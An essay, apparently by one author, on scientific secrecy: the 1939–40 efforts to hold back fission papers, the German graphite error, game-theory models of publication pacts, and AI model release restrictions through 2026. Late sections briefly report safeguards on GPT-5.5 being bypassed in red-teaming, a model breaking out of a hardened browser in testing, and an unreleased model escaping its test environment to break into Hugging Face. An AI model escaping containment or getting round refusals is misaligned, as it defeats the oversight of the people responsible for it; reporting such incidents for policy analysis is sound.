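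This gave the French very little to act on. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie. He said he was working on uranium fission, as he supposed every nuclear laboratory was, and asked for help finding a position for an Italian refugee, but he did not mention secrecy. The French could reasonably conclude that the idea was Szilárd's alone and that Fermi would publish first if they waited. No cable came. "We simply published", recalled Lew Kowarski, who worked with Joliot-Curie and Halban. On 18 March they announced in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

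The Columbia physicists had found the same thing independently and estimated about two neutrons per fission. They finished writing up their results on 15 March, the day German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia, and sent them to the *Physical Review* the next day. Three days later Szilárd and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi believed publication was basic to scientific morality, but he said this was a democracy and he would accept the majority's decision. The other two outvoted him, and he asked the journal to wait.

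Szilárd was about to send his cable to Paris when he heard of the French note. Fermi thought there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilárd replied that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, and everything depended on that number. He also expected the French to give way in the end, because the Americans could read French results while withholding their own. They took the dispute to George Pegram, the senior physicist who looked after the Columbia group, and he put off deciding.

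Without waiting for Szilárd, his friend Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré who was close to Halban, cabled Halban a definite proposal on 31 March. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing until it was certain that no harm would follow. Meanwhile, laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange their results in manuscript.

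Most of the people the organisers approached agreed. In Britain, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promised support and expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington that had been studying neutrons from uranium promised to withhold future papers. John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, could refer anyone else who submitted work on fission neutrons to the organisers. Bohr, who was visiting the United States, doubted that anyone could hide important results from military experts, but he went along with the plan. He drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to hold its papers, though he apparently did not post it at once.

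### The French refusal

Around 5 April the French cabled that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because the American press had reported similar results on 24 February. They meant a release by Science Service, a news agency, about the Carnegie group. The neutrons in that story came from fission fragments some seconds after fission, and there were too few to sustain a chain reaction. But on 16 March Science Service had wrongly described the French discovery as a confirmation of the Carnegie result. The French very likely saw this second release, which made it look as though their finding was already public and credited to others.

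Szilárd answered the next day that the delayed neutrons were harmless and that the Carnegie group had promised to cooperate. He asked whether the French would delay their papers too. Joliot-Curie replied that he had studied the question and thought they should publish now.

The press error probably did not decide Joliot-Curie's answer, since he gave the same one after Szilárd had corrected it. His team had other reasons, which Weart pieced together from their later recollections. Joliot-Curie believed in the international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy on principle. The French also thought that nuclear power was much closer than a bomb, and they needed to be first with discoveries to raise money for it. They doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact, which as far as they knew was proposed by two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. Even if everyone did,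 private copies circulating in four countries would probably reach Germany and the Soviet Union.

These were fair objections, but the organisers could have answered the one about refugees, because Bohr had agreed to the plan and Fermi was holding back his own paper. Neither of them told the French this. Weart thinks the French might have found the scheme more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them.

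After the refusal Pegram decided that secrecy was hopeless. Szilárd gave in, and Columbia asked the *Physical Review* to print the papers.

On 7 April the French sent *Nature* their estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons, and the journal published it on 22 April. The paper persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction in uranium was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government and began experimenting with uranium. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the Reich Ministry of Education, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote separately to the War Office. In the Soviet Union, Igor Kurchatov and others wrote to the Academy of Sciences at about this time, perhaps for the same reason. Official research followed in each country. Weart judges that the effort to prevent publication came "within an inch of success" and then failed disastrously.

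"Within an inch" seems generous, because physicists already knew from the note of 18 March that fission releases neutrons, and by April the pact could hide only how many. The number was still worth hiding, since a chain reaction looked barely possible at Columbia's estimate of two but comfortably possible at the French figure, which was too high. Measuring it also took ingenuity and a strong radioactive source, and only Paris and Columbia were trying. A working pact might therefore have kept German officials uninterested for some months. But it might have done the same in Britain, where the theoretical work that later prompted the Americans to act had yet to be done, so it is hard to say which side would have gained.

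### Papers withheld in 1940

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but those in the United States and the Soviet Union continued. Szilárd hoped that the new Uranium Committee would do something about this, and suggested to Briggs that a special fund supplement the salaries of young physicists who gave up publishing. The committee did almost nothing. At a meeting on 27 April 1940, Admiral Harold Bowen, attending as an observer, suggested that the scientists might censor themselves.

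Szilárd had already sent the *Physical Review* a long paper of his own in February 1940 and asked the journal not to print it until further notice. The paper calculated how a nuclear reactor would behave and concluded that there was a strong possibility of making one work. In late April he persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student in Fermi's group, to hold back his doctoral thesis on how uranium absorbs neutrons, which was already in proof.

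Szilárd found it harder to keep the graphite results secret. The Uranium Committee's first report, in November 1939, had recommended buying 4 tons of graphite to measure how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons, according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account of the project from August 1945. Fermi and Anderson made the measurement in spring 1940 and found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so graphite looked like a usable moderator. Szilárd asked Fermi not to publish the figure. Fermi lost his temper and called the idea absurd. This time Pegram came to agree with Szilárd and asked Fermi to keep the result secret, which he did.

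In late May Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, sent Szilárd a paper called "Atomic Energy from U238". Turner predicted that a reactor would produce the element now called plutonium, and that this element ought to fission. He had described the easiest route to a bomb without realising it. Szilárd wrote back that his own paper was secret, which implied an official policy that did not exist. Turner asked the *Physical Review* to delay publication.

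Szilárd could only persuade people he knew about. On 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson in Berkeley, who had bombarded uranium with neutrons and produced neptunium, the first step on Turner's route. They were studying elements heavier than uranium and had not seen how their work related to fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested the publication.

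By then Gregory Breit, a University of Wisconsin physicist who had talked at length with Szilárd and Wigner, had found a way to cover everyone. He had just joined the National Academy of Sciences and had a seat on its National Research Council, where he argued for censorship. The council set up a committee on publications and made Breit chairman of a subcommittee on uranium. On his own initiative, he wrote to journal editors with a plan. They would send him papers related to fission before printing them, and his group would circulate the papers by mail. The journals could print the harmless ones. The rest would go only to a limited number of researchers, and Breit expected to publish them eventually with their original dates and a note thanking the authors.

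The editors accepted the plan. Ernest Lawrence told Breit that he would have opposed it six months earlier, but now felt that "we are in many respects essentially on a war basis". The German army was overrunning France that month. Within a few weeks Breit's group controlled all American publication on fission, and the government had no part in it.

In his interview with Grace, Wellerstein rates the campaign for self-censorship as Szilárd's most important contribution, above the patent and the letter to Roosevelt. The campaign made physicists think concretely about secrecy and gave them Breit's system, their first serious one for reviewing papers. They expected it to be temporary, but civilian agencies and then the Army took it over, and it outlasted the emergency that produced it.

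### What Germany could have learned about plutonium and reactors

Hiding Turner's paper probably did very little to slow Germany. German physicists had the same idea about two months after Turner wrote, and they isolated neptunium by May 1941. Ord believes that the countries that could have benefited from McMillan and Abelson's letter did not notice it at the time. There is some doubt about Germany, because its physicists had the idea of plutonium only a month after the letter appeared. The evidence is clearer for the Soviet Union, whose physicists learned of plutonium from spies in 1943 and only then went back and read the letter, which had been in libraries for three years. They might have overlooked Turner's paper as well, although its title would have been harder to miss.

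Szilárd's paper on reactors may have been the more valuable secret. A reactor that uses natural uranium will not run if the uranium and the moderator are evenly mixed. It works best with lumps of uranium spaced in a lattice through the moderator, an arrangement Szilárd worked out in July 1939. The Germans mostly tried alternating layers and did not test a lattice until February 1945, a few weeks before Allied troops arrived. The Soviet team considered only even mixtures until 1943, so they concluded that a reactor would need enriched uranium. Weart thinks Szilárd's paper would surely have greatly stimulated reactor work in various countries.

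Historians have paid most attention to the figure for carbon, because Germany gave up on graphite and relied on heavy water. Almost all the world's heavy water came from one plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged.

### Bothe's graphite

The absorption cross section of a nucleus, $\sigma_a$, measures how readily it absorbs neutrons, expressed as the size of the target it presents. For carbon, physicists give it in millibarns (1 mb is $10^{-27}$ cm²). In December 1939, Werner Heisenberg, the leading theorist in the German project, estimated carbon's cross section at 3 mb. His colleague Karl-Heinz Höcker calculated that a reactor with a carbon moderator could not work if the cross section was above 7.8 mb.

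Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen tested this in Heidelberg in January 1941. They built a sphere of graphite 110 cm across, using the purest kind that the Siemens works made in bulk, put a neutron source in the middle and lowered the sphere into water. They measured how the density of slow neutrons changed with distance from the centre. This gave them the diffusion length $L$, a measure of how far slow neutrons spread before nuclei absorb them, and from it

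$$\sigma_a = \frac{1}{3N^2\sigma_s L^2}$$

where $N$ is the number of atoms per unit volume and $\sigma_s$ is the cross section for neutrons bouncing off carbon. Heisenberg's estimate implied an $L$ of 61 cm. Bothe and Jensen found 36 cm, and thus an absorption of about 9.2 mb.

They then tested whether the carbon or an impurity was absorbing the neutrons. They burned 3.6 kg of the graphite and measured how strongly the 3.3 g of ash absorbed neutrons. The ash accounted for only 1.7 millibarns of the absorption, so they attributed the remaining 7.5 ± 1 millibarns to the carbon itself. Bothe concluded that even the purest carbon would hardly work as a moderator unless the uranium was enriched.

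Weart argues that Pegram's decision mattered here. If Fermi and Anderson had published their low figure, the Germans would have had reason to doubt Bothe's result, and the course of the war might conceivably have changed. Halban and Kowarski, who had escaped to Britain, also preferred heavy water, and the British followed them. Ord agrees that graphite was a surprisingly important obstacle. Its quality should not have been hard to determine, but once a team had a wrong measurement, it saw no need to repeat the work. The British later learned of their error from the Americans, but nobody told the Germans about theirs.

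Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, dispute most of this story. They translated thirteen German reports and articles and recalculated the wartime measurements with modern data. The error came from boron, which captures slow neutrons more than 200,000 times as readily as carbon does. A few parts per million were enough to make graphite useless as a moderator. Bothe missed the boron because much of it escaped as vapour when he burned his sample, a process chemists did not fully understand until the 1950s. Heisenberg said in 1967 that Bothe had left air between the blocks, but Park and colleagues calculate that just 1% of air would have raised the result to 17.7 mb.

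Fermi had the same problem in the same month. He burned some American graphite in early January 1941 and found less than half the absorption he had expected from a chemical analysis. Szilárd guessed that boron was boiling away. Herbert MacPherson, a physicist at the National Carbon Company, told him this was unlikely, for much the same reason that Bothe gave in Heidelberg.

The German physicists did know about boron, at least collectively. In March 1940 Joos had warned the Army that it was the most dangerous impurity in carbon. He reported that strong electric heating did not remove it, and that only carbon made from sugar or starch was pure enough among the materials he had tested. Bothe had read this, but another laboratory had examined a graphite sample and found no boron. In April 1941 Wilhelm Hanle, who had worked with Joos, examined the Siemens graphite itself. He found between 2 and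 10 parts per million of boron and suggested that some had evaporated in Bothe's furnace. Bothe apparently never heard about this directly, but the Army did. In its review of February 1942, the Army conceded that carbon probably absorbed less than Bothe had said, but still rejected graphite because it judged that nobody could make it any purer in practice.

Park and colleagues' corrected figures suggest that the Army had a point about the graphite it could get:

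| Graphite | Absorption as measured in the war (mb) | Corrected (mb) |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens, Germany | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| National Carbon, ordinary grade | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| U.S. Graphite | 6.4 | 5.2 |
| Speer, from Pennsylvania coke | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| National Carbon, reactor grade | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| Pure carbon | – | 3.2 |

The impurities in the Siemens graphite absorbed about five times as many neutrons as those in the graphite used in the Chicago reactor, not counting the 3.2 mb due to carbon itself. The Americans had purer graphite mainly because they were lucky with raw materials. In the winter of 1941–42 two physicists visited the Speer company in Pennsylvania, which had found that coke from a nearby oil refinery was unusually clean. A test pile made with it in May 1942 reached a $k$ of 0.995. National Carbon then raised the temperature of its furnaces and made its workers wash their clothes in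 boron-free soap. Germany had lost its imports of American petroleum coke in January 1940 and was short of coke of any kind for making steel.

### Whether the secret mattered

The figure that Pegram kept out of print was probably wrong. Fermi and Anderson measured a neutron absorption cross section of 3.0 millibarns for ordinary commercial graphite, but its true value must have been more than 5 millibarns. Park and colleagues trace the error to a flaw in the standard method of the time. By accident, the result was close to the true value for pure carbon and the same as Heisenberg's estimate.

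Even so, the Germans would probably have taken notice of it. An article Bothe published in 1944 cites a 1941 *Physical Review* paper on how carbon scatters neutrons, so he was still following the American journals. He would have found it hard to ignore a measurement by Fermi that was well under half his own. It would also have appeared at the right time, since Joos thought carbon the most promising moderator in the spring of 1940, and in June Bothe wanted to start building with it at once.

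It is less clear that taking notice would have given Germany a reactor. By 1942 Hanle had told the Army roughly what Fermi's figure would have shown, and the Army did not change its mind. Höcker's calculations favoured heavy water even if carbon absorbed as few neutrons as Heisenberg thought. A German reactor made of Siemens graphite would have had to be so much larger than the one in Chicago that it would have been impractical.

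Park and colleagues are more convincing about Bothe's competence than about what Germany could have done. American manufacturers also resisted Szilárd's requests for graphite without boron, and in February 1941 he thought beryllium and heavy water looked more promising. But the Americans had not ruled out carbon, and the following winter they came across the clean coke. Once Bothe had blamed carbon, his colleagues had little reason to look for a cleaner source. Fermi's paper might have prompted them to look in 1940. Given the shortages, they probably would not have found enough clean coke, though this is a guess.

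Ord gives further evidence that publication matters less than people fear. He writes that Soviet physicists worked out how good a moderator graphite was and published the result in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and that the countries that needed it seem not to have noticed. This would be a striking test of Weart's argument, since the information Pegram was hiding would already have been public. But Ord does not name the paper or give a source, and Weart reports that Soviet scientists did not at first seriously consider carbon. Both accounts could be true, because a team that thought only of even mixtures could have measured carbon correctly and still seen no use for it. Even if German physicists overlooked a Soviet paper, they might well have read one by Fermi, who had won the Nobel Prize in 1938.

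Withholding papers also had drawbacks. The British spent time on a mistaken view of graphite that a published American paper could have corrected. When well-known names disappeared from American journals, Soviet physicists guessed that the United States was working on a bomb.

According to MIRI's summary of her study, Grace concluded that Szilárd's efforts probably slowed the German project "in expectation" (on average across the ways events might have gone), but may not have made much difference because Germany fell far behind for unrelated reasons. Later work on graphite mostly strengthens the second part of that conclusion. But in 1940 nobody in New York knew that Germany would run short of coke or that its Army would lose interest. Szilárd was asking his colleagues to delay some publications in case a German bomb was close, and given what they knew then, the delay was worth it.

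## Designing a publication agreement that holds

Nobody at Columbia or in Paris wanted to help Germany build a bomb, and the French called the 1939 proposal very reasonable but rejected it. Laboratories can all prefer that nobody publish and still publish, because each one's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do.

### Two laboratories

Suppose that laboratories A and B have made the same dangerous discovery. If neither publishes, the discovery stays secret, which is worth 3 points to each. If only one publishes, it gets 2 points of credit, and the other gets nothing because it has lost both the secret and the credit. If both publish, they split the credit and get 1 point each. The numbers are illustrative. In each cell, A's points come first.

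| | B stays silent | B publishes |
|---|---|---|
| A stays silent | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A publishes | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both stay silent, neither gains by publishing, because it would get 2 points instead of 3. If each expects the other to publish, neither gains by staying silent, because it would get 0 points instead of 1. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together if they trust each other and otherwise settle for a hare each.

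Let $q$ be the probability, in A's judgement, that B will stay silent. On average, silence is worth $3q$ to A and publishing is worth $2q + (1-q) = 1 + q$, so A should stay silent only if $q$ is above one half. More generally, if the secret is worth $s$ and sole credit is worth $c$, A needs

$$q > \frac{c}{2s - c}$$

If $s$ drops from 3 to 2.5, perhaps because A thinks a bomb is unlikely, the trust A needs rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If A values credit as much as keeping the secret, no amount of trust is enough.

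This fits the French refusal fairly well. The French thought a bomb was remote, which lowered $s$, and they needed discoveries to raise money, which raised $c$. They also had little reason to put $q$ high. The Americans, too, worried that others would not hold back. Weart records that the Hungarian physicist Eugene Wigner wrote to Paul Dirac to ask for British support and called the matter urgent, because the Americans realised they might lose out if others published and they did not.

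Szilárd answered this fear by arguing that a lone publisher loses, because the silent laboratories can read his results and he cannot see theirs. Suppose this information shifts half a point from the publisher to the silent rival. Publishing alone now brings 1.5 points, and staying silent while the other publishes brings 0.5. The trust A needs to stay silent falls from one half to one quarter.

The argument depends on the others staying silent after the first paper appears. In 1939 Fermi thought the French note had ended the secrecy, and Columbia gave up on it within weeks. A group that publishes also gets the credit at once, whereas the harm from not seeing other people's work builds up over months. A group that is already ahead loses the least. The French needed nothing from New York to estimate the number of neutrons.

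### Many laboratories

Secrets get much harder to keep as the number of laboratories grows. If each of $n$ laboratories independently publishes with probability $p$, the chance that none publishes is $(1-p)^n$. When $p$ is 10%, that chance is 59% for 5 laboratories and 12% for 20. For 20 laboratories to have a 90% chance of keeping the secret, $p$ would have to be about 0.5%. The risk also grows over time. If each laboratory has a 10% chance of publishing each year, 5 laboratories have a 21% chance of keeping the secret for three years.

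This can happen even if nobody cares about credit. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group in which any member can take a step that affects everyone, such as publishing. Nobody knows the step's true value for the common good, so each member estimates it with some random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If the true value is negative, nobody should act, but someone will if even one member's estimate is too optimistic by a large enough margin. Suppose the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value is −1. One member alone would mistakenly act about 16% of the time, while in a group of four the chance that at least one member does so is about 50%. The paper calls this problem the unilateralist's curse.

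A careful member can correct for the unilateralist's curse without consulting the others, by asking what the step would be worth if everyone else had decided against it. In one version of the model, four members do best if each acts only when they estimate the step's value to be above 1, instead of above 0. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can make this calculation in practice. They also suggest that members share evidence, or vote and follow the result even if they disagree with it. Fermi accepted such a vote in March 1939, when two colleagues outvoted him on whether to publish his own paper.

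Their example from nuclear history is less convincing. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, saw in 1939 that uranium might make a bomb. He kept quiet until the war began, then told colleagues, and they write that this alone triggered the British project. But George Thomson had already decided in the spring of 1939 to warn the British government, and it was the calculation by Frisch and Peierls that made a bomb look feasible.

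The formula $(1-p)^n$ also assumes that laboratories decide independently, which they did not. Linked decisions can make secrecy more likely. At $p = 0.1$, five laboratories that always decide alike would keep a secret 90% of the time, instead of the 59% the formula gives. The outbreak of war had a similar effect, because it silenced physicists in Britain, France and Germany together. Rivalry makes secrecy less likely, since each new competitor gives the others more reason to hurry, and a second paper looks harmless once the first is out.

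Laboratories also differ in how likely they are to publish. If four out of five are sure to keep quiet and the fifth has a 50% chance of publishing, the average $p$ is still 0.1, but the secret is kept only half the time. In the spring of 1939 only Paris and Columbia were measuring the neutrons, so Szilárd's friends could collect promises all over Britain and America and still fail without one from Paris.

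Some people reject the idea of deferring to the group at all. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support deference. Much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries, and under a rule of deference Daniel Ellsberg apparently should not have leaked the Pentagon Papers. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. The objection seems weaker for weapons research, because a group that wrongly withholds a paper can publish it later, but it cannot take back a paper it has published.

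### Better terms

The American agreement of 1940 held and the pact of 1939 did not, so comparing them gives some evidence about which terms matter. The evidence is limited because their circumstances also differed. The 1940 agreement covered one country while France was collapsing, whereas the 1939 pact needed four countries at peace to cooperate. Lawrence's admission that he would have opposed censorship six months earlier suggests that the war was much of the reason the 1940 agreement held.

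A trusted sender raises $q$. Weisskopf's cable said that the Columbia authors had agreed to delay their papers, but the French had only his word for it. Fermi could have settled the point by signing the cable. When Breit wrote to editors in 1940 as the chairman of an official-sounding subcommittee, they agreed. Szilárd had already persuaded Turner by implying that a policy existed, but that method is not one to copy because it fails as soon as someone checks.

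Depositing dated papers with a journal, as Weisskopf and Breit both proposed, reduces the advantage of printing first. Suppose a deposit guarantees each laboratory half the credit, whoever prints. In the table, a silent laboratory then gets 1 point when its rival publishes, and a lone publisher gets 1 point instead of 2. Silence is then never the worse choice for A, however little it trusts B. In *Secrets*, a review of Wellerstein's book on nuclear secrecy, Bernstein describes how Seaborg's group sent two letters on the discovery of plutonium to the *Physical Review*, which held back the details until after the war. The wait does not seem to have hurt Seaborg, who shared the 1951 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But a deposit protects only scientific credit, so it would not have helped the French raise money for a reactor from people who could not know what the French had found.

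A guaranteed publication date is also little use to someone who needs a paper out this year to get a job. Szilárd proposed a fund for young physicists in that position. He told Briggs that a physicist without a name should not have to withhold work "without being offered some compensation". Weart presumes that he was answering objections from the younger men at Columbia. The fund would have cost little to try, but it never existed, so nobody knows whether it would have worked. Anderson held back his thesis without it, but he worked closely with Fermi and Szilárd, and a student elsewhere might have been less willing.

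Journal review probably did the most good, because fewer people had to cooperate. Nearly all important American physics papers passed through one office, John Tate's at the *Physical Review*. A reviewer can also catch a paper whose authors don't know it is dangerous. McMillan and Abelson could have signed a pact on fission and still published their letter on neptunium. Biologists copied the idea in the early 2000s, when a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for possible misuse after two studies that some people thought could help bioweapons makers. Such screening works only if researchers need the journals.

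An agreement also has to come before the key result, and this may be the hardest condition to meet. In 1935 Szilárd was too early for anyone to believe him, and by the end of March 1939 the French had published. The best time was the six weeks or so between his letter to Joliot-Curie and the French note, when physicists knew about fission but did not know whether it released neutrons. He could have asked them to promise that anyone who found more than one neutron per fission would deposit the paper instead of publishing it. People who think a result is unlikely give up very little by promising to hold it back. In 1940 the organisers intervened before either the figure for carbon or Turner's paper was in print.

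Under an official order, laboratories in one country have little reason to doubt that the others will comply, because each knows that they face the same penalty. The physicists of 1940 kept their agreement without one. An order has no force abroad, and Bostrom and colleagues note that obeying national law can move the unilateralist's curse from laboratories to governments, so that the most optimistic government decides for everyone. Orders are also hard to end. The bomb's secrecy lasted longer than even the military planners expected; Wellerstein told Grace that they thought most of it would stop shortly after the war. An agreement should therefore have an end date, after which someone must make the case for renewing it.

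### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI released only the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that writes coherent paragraphs of text. That version had 124 million parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that OpenAI withheld the larger versions because people might use them to generate fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. OpenAI then released larger versions in May, August and November, ending with the full model of 1.5 billion parameters. Between releases it looked for misuse and shared the larger models with research partners. In August OpenAI said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the version it had just released, could still change its release plan.

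OpenAI acted alone in withholding GPT-2, so anyone able to build a similar model could release it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that several researchers replicated GPT-2 in whole or in part. One of them, Connor Leahy, announced that he would release his copy in defiance of OpenAI. He changed his mind after people argued with him, but two researchers from Brown University released their own version that August, months before OpenAI released the original.

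By November OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", and conceded that motivated people could replicate such models without a release. This is weak evidence about whether the caution was needed, because GPT-2 was not good enough to be much use to a criminal, and OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as the text became more reliable. The delay was low-stakes practice, and it showed that one company's restraint lasts only about as long as its technical lead.

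### Restricted models in 2026

The leading companies now publish much less. *AI firms grow less transparent as models grow more powerful* (Anews, 2026), which relays a report by Axios, cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the most advanced models are the least transparent and that companies disclose little about how they train them. Deciding who may use the models is harder than deciding what to publish.

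In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview, which can find serious security flaws in software, only to a small group of organisations so that they could prepare their defences. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public that same month. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), GPT-5.5 was almost as good as Mythos at carrying out a cyberattack. OpenAI relied on training the model to refuse dangerous requests from ordinary users, but Britain's AI Security Institute found a way around all these refusals in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version. Anthropic bore the disadvantages of holding back, but how much this improved safety depended partly on OpenAI's safeguards.

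The same month, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V4 model, which it estimated was three to six months behind the best models. If that is right, withholding a model delays others by months. Against cyberattacks, that delay may help a good deal, because defenders can use the stronger model to find and repair flaws before attackers have a comparable one. Physicists in 1939 could not have used extra months to make cities resistant to atomic bombs.

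Hashim reports in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that in June the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 publicly yet, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff the government would approve access customer by customer. Hashim calls this a licensing regime in all but name and complains that it had no defined standard for what makes a model safe to release, but he is glad the government acted. An order like this can bind both OpenAI and Anthropic, which deals with the problem of April, but it does not bind DeepSeek.

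The most elaborate restrictions so far are on GPT-6 Astra. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company rated it "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to get that rating. Under OpenAI's rules a model is Critical if it can do either of two things without a person guiding it:

- find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working attacks;
- plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a protected target, given only a general goal.

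In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the computer running it. OpenAI therefore planned to release the model widely but open its advanced cyber work only to a small group of testers at first, and later to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* describes an earlier, tiered OpenAI scheme for such access, in which users prove who they are and those who pass stricter checks get more permissive models.

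For everyone else, the protection depends on refusals and monitoring. When OpenAI tested requests designed to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Small risks add up over many attempts, as they do over many laboratories. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, someone making ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. The real risk should be lower, because OpenAI also runs separate filters and monitors accounts over time, but a company with millions of users needs very low failure rates. OpenAI warns that tight filters will also sometimes stop legitimate work, including work by defenders.

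Companies also gain from these restrictions. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI sees sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. When Google announced Gemini 4 Argon in the autumn, it first gave access only to selected cybersecurity workers. Xataka's *Google ha presentado Gemini 4 pero casi nadie puede usarlo* (2026) observes that limiting access also protects a company's competitive advantage, and that outsiders could hardly check Google's published results. The safety reasons can still be true, but these benefits may lead a company to restrict a model for longer than safety requires.

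Keeping a model entirely private does not remove the danger either. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous* (2026), a scornful summary of reporting by Axios, describes staff at both companies arguing in November over whether to keep future models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson answered that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". The events of July support this, because an unreleased model was among those that escaped OpenAI's test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

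### Open weights and the case for openness

A company that releases an open-weight model cannot withdraw it the way OpenAI can withdraw access to Astra, and anyone who downloads the model can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. As a precaution, Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service before it planned to release the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records that the weights leaked 12 days later. A company that plans an open release should therefore do its safety tests before it gives anyone access. OpenAI did something like this before it released its gpt-oss models in 2025. It trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and released the models after judging that even this copy fell short of its "High" risk level.

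There is still a good case for openness. Outsiders can study an open model without asking its maker's permission, and they can adapt it to uses that no company would pay for. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) gives the example of languages with too little text to train a model from scratch. Openness also spreads power that a few companies would otherwise hold. Vannevar Bush made a related point about physics when he wrote to President Truman in September 1945. He argued that the United States could not keep scientific secrets from Russia without also keeping them from most American scientists.

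Whether openness helps defenders more than attackers depends on the subject. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) argues that AI researchers borrowed too much from computer security, where publishing a flaw often favours defence. In its account, the balance depends on whether adequate defences are possible and whether attackers would discover the knowledge anyway. A software company can often repair a published flaw in days, but nobody can so quickly fix people's willingness to believe a forged message or their vulnerability to a new disease. By this test, most open-weight releases are justifiable as long as they stay well behind models that defenders have already had time to use. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon is an exception, because delaying its release by a few months would not produce a defence.

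The agreement should also not restrict publishing evidence about danger. In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted some control over what outside evaluators publish about their models because they were worried about trade secrets, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Ukrainian news site РБК-Украина in *Контроль вместо безопасности*. More than 200 researchers signed a letter calling for fully independent evaluation. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* had proposed part of a remedy five years earlier. A neutral board would decide who gets early access, so that evaluators need not fear losing it after an unflattering report.

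Companies that want to hold back together also need some openness. In an essay that November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for industry-wide limits, with progress beyond them depending on how well laboratories understand their models' behaviour. He also released figures on OpenAI's progress in pretraining, the first stage of building a model. Such figures can show rivals how far a company has got without revealing its methods. If the other companies published theirs and let outsiders check them, each company would have better reason to believe that the rest were holding back.

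## Scientists' warnings and advice to governments

Physicists could slow other people's work by withholding papers, but only a government could build a bomb or decide how to use it. Between 1939 and 1945, scientists in Britain and the United States sent officials warnings and proposals. Officials usually acted on advice to investigate or build the weapon, though sometimes after long delays, but they rejected nearly all advice to hold back.

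| Advice | Who carried it | Where it ended up |
|---|---|---|
| Einstein–Szilárd letter, 1939 | An economist who knew Roosevelt | A small committee |
| Frisch–Peierls memorandum, 1940 | The head of their physics department | A serious British study |
| MAUD report, 1941 | Official post, then a visiting physicist | A safe in Washington, then Roosevelt |
| Bohr's proposal, 1944 | A judge, a minister and Bohr himself | Rejection by Roosevelt and Churchill |
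| Franck Report, June 1945 | Its chairman | The War Secretary's office |
| Szilárd's petition, July 1945 | The Army | The War Secretary's office |

### The letter to Roosevelt

Einstein's letter of August 1939 began as a plan to keep uranium from Germany. According to the Library of Congress' *Einstein's Fateful Letter* (2020), Szilárd, Teller and Wigner first approached Einstein because he knew the Queen of Belgium, and the Belgian Congo had rich uranium ore. The letter he signed on 2 August went to Roosevelt instead. In it he warned that a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium might lead to extremely powerful bombs, which a boat could carry into a port but which might be too heavy for an aircraft. He did not ask the President to build a bomb, but to appoint someone to keep in touch with the physicists, watch over the supply of ore and help find money for experiments.

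Szilárd gave the letter to Alexander Sachs, an economist who advised Roosevelt informally. War broke out in September, and Sachs did not see the President until 11 October. According to OSTI, the US Department of Energy's scientific information office, Szilárd and his colleagues took Roosevelt's inaction as a sign that he did not take the threat seriously. Sachs recalled Roosevelt agreeing that the aim was "to see that the Nazis don't blow us up", in a remark Wellerstein quotes on his blog, Restricted Data. The Uranium Committee first met on 21 October, ten days after Sachs saw Roosevelt, according to a chronology in The Spokesman-Review, an American newspaper.

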